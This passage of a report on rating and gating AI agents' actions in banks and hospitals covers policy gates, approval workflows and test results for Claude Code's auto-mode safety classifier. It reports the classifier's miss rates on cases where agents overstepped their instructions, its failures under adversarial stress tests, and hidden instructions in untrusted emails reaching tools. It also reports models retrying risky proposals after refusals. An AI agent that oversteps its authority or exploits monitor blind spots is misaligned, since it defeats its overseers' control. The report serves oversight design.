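Including agents in the guidance would not have given banks a binding rule either. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. Banks can still apply its idea of materiality to agents. A model can be material because of its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, or its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. Purpose works much like a trigger, since it can call for rigorous oversight even when a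 model's exposure is small.

Regulators have started to fill the gap. Federal agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks. A later OCC framework for examiners (2026) covers agents and what it calls "Super Intelligence" in work such as credit decisions and payments, and includes an illustrative method for assigning risk tiers. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' exclusion of agents from their guidance.

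A bank could therefore face different tiers in different examinations. It is safer to record the facts about each agent, such as which payments it can release and who approves them, than to record only its tier. The bank can then use those facts to assign a tier under whichever scheme an examiner uses.

### Triggers in AI vendors' usage policies

A company's contract with its AI vendor can require human review even where the law does not. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, insurance, credit, housing and employment. Google's prohibited-use policy more narrowly prohibits unsupervised automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields. Anthropic's policy, in the version effective September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review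 advice and decisions in fields such as healthcare and law before they become final. This requirement covers consumer products but not dealings between businesses.

The hospital's prescription renewals are probably high-stakes medical decisions under OpenAI's wording, so a person would have to review them even in a state that let software act alone. Google's rule applies less clearly, because approving a patient's request does not obviously harm the patient's rights. Anthropic's rule could cover a message to a patient but not a bill to an insurer.

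Breaking a usage policy is not a crime, but the vendor can cut off access, so the hospital could suddenly lose its agent. The policies are broad, and a large customer may have negotiated different terms. The hospital should check its own contract, follow the stricter of the law and the contract, and check again when it changes models or the vendor revises its terms.

### The hospital agent under two schemes

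TrustX would rate the hospital's agent as high-risk as soon as it could read a patient's record, because health records are regulated data. Removing its access to prescriptions and ventilation would not lower the tier. If the hospital instead used six agents, each with one task, their ratings would show whether the framework distinguishes between the tasks.

| Task | Class under Agent Reliability Profiles | Tier under TrustX |
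|---|---|---|
| Reads a record | A1, read | High, because of patient data |
| Drafts an appeal | A3, draft, fully reversible | High, because of patient data |
| Promises a fee waiver | A7, external communication, hard to reverse | High, because of patient data |
| Submits a bill to Medicare | Probably A10, regulatory filing | High, because of patient data |
| Renews a prescription | No suitable class | High, because of patient data |
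| Changes ventilation | No suitable class | Medium or high |

The ventilation agent is the only one that might avoid the top tier, although it could spread a dangerous infection. It needs no patient data. Its reversibility score could be 1, because staff can restore the old setting in seconds, or 3, because nobody can reverse an infection. A scheme that grades reversibility needs to define reversibility as undoing either the action or the harm.

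The action classes separate the first four tasks much better, but they do not cover the last two. Hsu and colleagues designed their scheme for finance and say that experts in other fields would have to adapt it.

The hospital could combine the approaches by checking each action for triggers first, then using scored factors for whatever is left:

| Action | Trigger | Tier | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
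| Reads a record | None; data sensitivity is a scored factor | Medium | Access only to current cases; software logs every read |
| Drafts an appeal | None while it remains a draft | Low | A staff member checks and sends it |
| Promises a fee waiver | Gives up money the hospital is owed | Medium within a pre-approved limit, otherwise high | Fixed wording within the limit; a billing manager approves the rest |
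| Submits a bill to Medicare | Makes a regulated claim for payment | High | Trained coders check a sample before each batch goes out |
| Renews a prescription | Could injure the patient | High | A clinician approves it |
| Changes ventilation | Could injure patients and staff | High | The agent has no access; an engineer makes the change |

The three high-tier rows each have a different control. A clinician can reasonably approve each renewal, but a hospital that submits thousands of bills a day cannot have someone study every one. The agent would save so little time on the ventilation task that the hospital can leave that task to staff.

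The fee waiver shows why a money limit needs a lawyer's input. Waiving $150 once is cheap, but routinely waiving Medicare patients' share of their costs can break anti-kickback law. The pre-approved limit should therefore not cover waivers for those patients, whatever the amount.

### One decisive fact or a weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a company give more weight to the dimensions it cares about most, but it cannot make many triggers each sufficient on their own. Suppose a company takes a weighted average of scores from 1 to 3 and calls an agent high-risk at 2 or above. If one dimension has a share *w* of the total weight and scores 3, and every other dimension scores 1, the average is 1 + 2*w*, which reaches 2 only if *w* is at least half. At most two dimensions can each have half the weight, but the hospital has at least three facts that should each be enough alone: legal commitment,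 regulated claims and possible injury.

Using the highest individual tier as the overall tier solves this problem and is easy to explain. Hsu and colleagues use similar logic for evidence, setting a profile's overall assurance level to the lowest level on any of its four axes. The drawback is that moderate risks never add up. Under TrustX, an agent with twelve 2s gets the same tier as an agent with a single 2, though the first has some weakness in every area. The rule also tempts people to record a 2 when a single 3 would have burdensome consequences.

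The better rule is for triggers to set the minimum tier and for the scored factors to raise it but never lower it. The hospital's prescription renewals would then stay in the top tier however few patients they involved, and its record-reading could move up from medium if the agent gained access to every patient's file. Someone still has to choose the score at which an action moves up, and setting it too low would crowd the top tier again.

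### Rating risk before or after controls

Some schemes mix the danger of an action with the safeguards around it. TrustX, for example, reduces the autonomy score to 1 if a person approves every action. Relying on the resulting rating can be circular. If the hospital rates prescription renewals as low-risk because a clinician approves each one, a manager may later remove the clinician because the rating is low.

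Rating actions before applying controls avoids this and shows which safeguards the hospital needs. But a company that records only the uncontrolled risk cannot see whether its safeguards have helped, and its staff get no credit for building them. IMDA asks companies to limit what the agent can do and then judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The hospital can record the risk both before and after controls, using the first rating to choose safeguards and the second to decide whether to launch.

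In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, sort agents by autonomy, reversibility and the scale of possible harm. They argue that if an irreversible error could cause a larger loss than a company is willing to accept, catching it afterwards is no substitute for preventing it.

Suppose a bank's agent can release an irrecoverable $2 million payment, and in a bad year there is a 0.1 percent chance that it releases a wrong one. The expected loss is only $2,000. Nagaraj and Lee look instead at the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 percent. The wrong payment would account for a tenth of those cases, so the average loss across them is at least $200,000. If the bank tolerates at most $50,000 on this measure, it has to remove the agent's ability to release such payments or route them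 through a separate system.

This result assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the payment before it leaves, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that it weakens if one can. A reviewer who stops 90 percent of wrong payments would reduce the $200,000 to $20,000, which the bank can tolerate, but one who stops only half would leave $100,000, which is too much. The rating after controls is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes. These numbers, like those in the paper, are illustrative, and nobody yet has good data for estimating them.

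### Rating the action, the agent or the platform

A single rating for the whole agent works for deciding whether to launch it but, as with Dayos's IT requests, is too coarse for daily work. Rating each action is more proportionate, but someone has to keep the ratings up to date as tools and tasks change.

Splitting the work among several agents is a useful compromise. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. If the hospital's appeals agent has no login for the prescription system, its rating doesn't need to account for prescriptions, unless another agent will renew a prescription whenever the appeals agent requests it.

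Neither approach works well when employees create agents faster than anyone can review them. BNY, a large US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose rating the platform by the most that any agent on it could do. Software would make actions above that ceiling unavailable, so a new agent would start with known limits. However, one flaw in the platform could affect every agent at once, and a single agent that got past the ceiling would invalidate every agent's rating.

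### Rating chains of actions

Suppose one of the hospital's agents drafts messages and another sends whatever appears in an outbox. Drafting was low-risk when a staff member checked each message. Once the second agent sends messages automatically, drafting "we will waive your fee" amounts to making the promise.

TrustX gives a group of agents the tier of its highest-risk member. This rule is simple and prevents a company from hiding a risky agent among harmless ones. But it can overrate a group whose risky member has little to do with the others, and underrate a group of medium-risk agents that together carry out a high-risk action. Hsu and colleagues want the company to record such combined actions as a separate class and test the whole system.

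Testing every chain is impractical because six actions can form 30 ordered pairs and 120 ordered groups of three, even if no action repeats. To reduce the work, the hospital can start with the actions that affect someone outside the software, such as sending a message or renewing a prescription, and trace back to what can lead to them. IMDA recommends a related technique called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data moves through a system. If text from a patient's email can reach the renewal tool without a check, the chain should have the same tier as the renewal and be protected against hidden instructions.

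The hospital still needs deadline alerts, because tracing would miss an appeal that one agent drafts and no other agent sends.

### When to reclassify

A rating can become wrong even if the organisation using the agent doesn't modify it. The vendor may update the model, a regulator may change a rule, or staff may start using the agent for a new group of patients. IMDA recommends a review after technical changes, changes in the business setting, unusual behaviour or new legal requirements. Nagaraj and Lee would validate the agent again after every new version of the underlying model, because an update can change several kinds of risk at once.

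Reviewing every change in full would be slow, so IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor ones, such as refinements to a prompt. But even a one-sentence change to a prompt can add a trigger. If the hospital adds "offer to waive the fee if the patient is upset" to the agent's instructions, the agent will now make legal commitments. The hospital should base the level of review on whether a change adds an action or a trigger, not on how much text or code it alters.

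Scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody reported. Stanford requires an annual review of high-risk systems, while the example profiles from Hsu and colleagues expire after one month, or sooner if there is a material change. A year is a long time between reviews when an agent's model may change several times. But monthly reviews of 200 agents, at two hours each, would take a company 400 hours a month, and staff might start renewing ratings without checking them. The hospital could review its prescription and billing actions monthly and the drafting of appeals once a year, and suspend any permission whose review is overdue. It should not suspend an action that patients depend on, such as prescription renewals, until a clinician is ready to take over.

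## Applying the tier when the agent acts

A risk tier has no effect unless software checks each action against it before the action runs. Suppose the hospital's agent is about to email a patient, "Our billing error caused your late fee, so we will waive the $150." The amount is within the limit the hospital approved in advance, but the first half of the sentence admits fault.

### From request to decision

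The hospital can put a policy gate between the agent and its tools. The gate is a separate program that holds the login details for the mailbox, so the agent can ask for an email but cannot send one itself. The gate works in five steps:

1. It identifies the tool and its parameters, here the email tool, the patient's address and the text.
2. It looks up which triggers apply.
3. It allows the action, refuses it or holds it for a person.
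4. If it holds the action, it shows the approver the exact email, who will receive it and what the hospital gives up.
5. It sends the approved version and records the decision.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design from the software company SuperAgentX AI, describes each request by who is acting, what they want to do, what it affects and the context. The gate returns a decision and any duties that come with it. For example, it could allow and log a $150 waiver for a privately insured patient, but send the same waiver for a Medicare patient to the billing manager.

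The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing the approver the action, its likely impact, the agent's earlier steps and its reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver that never receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. People can be persuaded too, so the hospital should show the email and its effect first and the agent's explanation last.

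The facts can change while a request waits. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a gate that prices agents' actions as an insurer would. The gate issues a signed permit for each action, and the permit lapses if the action or the relevant data has changed since the check. If a clerk has waived the patient's fee since then, the permit no longer matches the data and the gate has to check the request again.

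Approvers are sometimes away, so AWS advises setting a time limit on each approval request. If no one responds in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system takes a safe default action. For the fee email, the default can be to send nothing, though that would be wrong for a notice with a legal deadline. AWS also recommends logging who decided, when and why, and monitoring how many requests are waiting.

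### Fixed rules and judgement

A fixed rule can detect a trigger that appears in the tool or its parameters. If the trigger depends on meaning, someone or something has to read the content.

| Action | A fixed rule can check | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, recipient, total for the day | Whether anyone asked for it |
| Regulatory filing | Use of the filing tool | Whether the contents are true |
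| Email | Number of recipients, attachments | Whether it admits fault or makes a promise |
| Change to a patient's record | Which field changes | Whether the notes support the new entry |

Fixed rules are quick and predictable, but they can miss the combined effect of several actions. In one of Chen's tests, the gate stopped a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons, which total the same amount. Chen fixed this by having the gate assess all ten coupons together before the agent issued the first one.

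A list of forbidden phrases would catch "our billing error" in the hospital's email but miss "this should never have happened to you". It would also needlessly block "we found no billing error". The hospital could instead have a second language model classify each message.

The best-documented classifier of this kind is in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model reviews actions in place of the user. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions such as reading files. The classifier then makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest, leaning towards blocking, and reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

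Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

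In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The hospital's classifier could make the same mistake if a clerk told the agent to "sort out this patient's bill", an instruction that does not clearly authorise an admission of fault.

Results also depend heavily on the test. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate of 81 percent, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. All these tests involved programming and computer systems, so the hospital would have to measure error rates on its own emails.

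### Replacing an action with a safer one

Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck or prompt it to try again. In auto mode, the agent is told why the classifier blocked an action and can look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the run ends.

Chen goes further by giving every action a safe default, which the gate uses when it does not allow the original. The default depends on which of seven classes the action belongs to:

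| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | Run it as requested |
| Adds data | Save an internal note | Run it as requested |
| Changes data | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destroys data | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | Run it as requested |
| Large payment | Refund a large order | Draft it for a person to approve |
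| Binds a third party | File a compliance report | Pass it to a person |

The gate first checks whether an action involves a third party. A payment that also commits a supplier therefore goes in the last class, however small, because the company cannot reverse the supplier's obligation by itself. The company sets the threshold between small and large payments in advance.

The third-party marker is close to a trigger for legal commitments, but Chen also applies it to ordinary emails to customers, so an appointment reminder would be in the same class as an admission of fault. The second class is too lenient for a hospital, since an agent that adds an unsupported diagnosis to a patient's record is only adding data, which the gate would allow. The hospital would need its own triggers for legal commitments and for additions to patient records.

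For each action in the four riskier classes, Chen's gate makes a cautious estimate of how much extra loss the action could cause compared with its safe default. If the estimate fits within the agent's remaining budget, the action runs instead of the default, and the budget falls by the estimated amount even if nothing goes wrong. With a large enough budget, the gate would let the agent file a compliance report without asking anyone. A company that wants a person to approve every filing needs a separate rule that no budget can override.

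### Tests of the two insurance schemes

Chen recorded what three language models did in four database scenarios without a gate, then replayed the same 360 runs at different budgets. At a budget of 6,250, the average loss was $227 and no run carried out its most destructive action. At 6,500, 53 percent of runs did, and the average loss rose to $947. The 4 percent increase in the budget quadrupled the loss because the most destructive action now fit within the budget. A company using this method would need to know where such jumps occur before setting a budget.

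Chen also simulated five customer-service cases, counting both wrongly refused and wrongly paid refunds as losses. A simple limit on each action released 75 percent of the agent's authority, a measure that gives riskier actions more weight, and led to an average loss of $287. The budgeted gate released 77 percent, with an average loss of $147. The result is promising, but it rests on five cases and on loss figures that Chen chose.

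In a live test, three models worked on a real database with a budget of 500. Chen reports that the gate prevented the expected loss in all 30 runs. This was almost guaranteed because deleting the table required about 6,400, far more than the budget. One of the 30 runs was also just a failed connection to a model. The models' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. They made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more risky proposals, depending on the model and the task. If each proposal went to a person, one refusal could lead to several more requests.

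Chen's main comparison is less reliable. Chen reports that the budget needed to release half of an agent's authority varies 22-fold between settings, but gives two incompatible figures for the database.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses estimated losses to decide when a person should step in. Its method scores each action in an agent's log, combines the scores with the customer's assets and the insurance terms, and calls for a review only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of reviewing. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, the method cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. It reviewed 18.8 percent of the runs, while a method using a panel of AI models had to review 51.3 percent to give the same protection.

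The losses in that study are modelled, because insurers do not yet have enough real claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the labelling rules but not the dollar amounts. The same model also chose which runs to review and estimated the benefit, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The underlying risk score was only modestly good at identifying failed runs, scoring 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

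The study also found that more accurate premiums did not reduce losses. Insurance can compensate a company for an agent's mistake, but preventing the mistake requires a control that takes effect before the agent acts.

### Harm that detection cannot undo

Nagaraj and Lee use an illustrative simulation of agents that handle customer accounts to support their case for preventing unbearable, irreversible losses. In the simulation, reviewers stop nine in ten of the harmful actions they examine but cannot examine everything, and about 0.066 percent of sessions still end in an irreversible transfer, typically of about $80,000. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 transfers, and a company that set its limit at 0.1 percent of sessions would accept up to 1,000.

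Discovering the transfers the next day would not bring the money back, so the company would have to make it impossible for the agent to take such actions. The simulation is more persuasive than the paper's formal proof because the reviewers in it can stop some irreversible actions.

The argument applies only to losses that are both irreversible and too large to bear. The hospital may never recover the $150 from a mistaken waiver, but it can afford a few such mistakes, so logging the waivers and checking a sample is enough.

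### How much human approvers catch

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

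Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked only 943. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a real database. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, did not publish how long people spent on each request. Those times would help show whether people had read the request.

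Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

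Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission checks or its approval requests for system commands. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore have less oversight than its policy suggests.

### Judging autonomy from the approval log

Hsu and colleagues would rate an agent's autonomy by what its approvers actually do. A bank might configure an agent for tier T2, which requires a person to approve every material action. If the log shows that people approve by reflex, the agent belongs in the more autonomous T3.

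They suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. The bank would also occasionally plant incorrect proposals, record whether reviewers caught them, and intercept any they approved. This method has only been suggested, with no test results or pass mark.

Suppose the hospital plants 20 prescription renewals with the wrong dose, and clinicians stop 17. That is 85 percent, but with only 20 tests the true rate could be from about 62 to 97 percent. The hospital would need more tests, spread over busy and quiet shifts, and would have to make sure no planted renewal could reach a pharmacy.

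The water utility assumed in its safety calculation that an operator would miss 1 in 10 of the agent's errors, but Anthropic's testers missed more than 8 in 10. The testers' work was very different from the operators', but the gap is large enough that the utility should test its operators, even roughly, before relying on the assumption.

### Whether human approval can work at scale

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports the view that human approval is not always the right safeguard for companies with thousands of agents. Arithmetic supports this view. If 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, reviewing each action for 30 seconds would require more than 200 full-time reviewers.

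The usual answer is to ask people to review far fewer actions. If 0.8 percent of 200,000 daily actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a gate that flagged all the irreversible actions and no others would produce 1,600 requests a day. Seventeen reviewers could then spend five minutes on each request.

Some evidence supports this approach. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual steps. They seem to engage more with a whole plan, although they may reject many plans because they want something different rather than because they spot a danger. The testers' decline over a session also suggests that fewer requests would help.

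Reducing the number of requests would not be enough, because the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The gate also has to send each request to someone who understands it and has time to check it. A hospital could let a classifier screen routine emails and send only suspected admissions of fault to the billing manager. It could not use a classifier this way where the law requires a qualified person to decide.

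Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment did not test the arrangement that supporters of fewer gates have in mind, in which qualified reviewers see a few consequential requests a day. The people in the experiment saw a long series of mostly routine commands.
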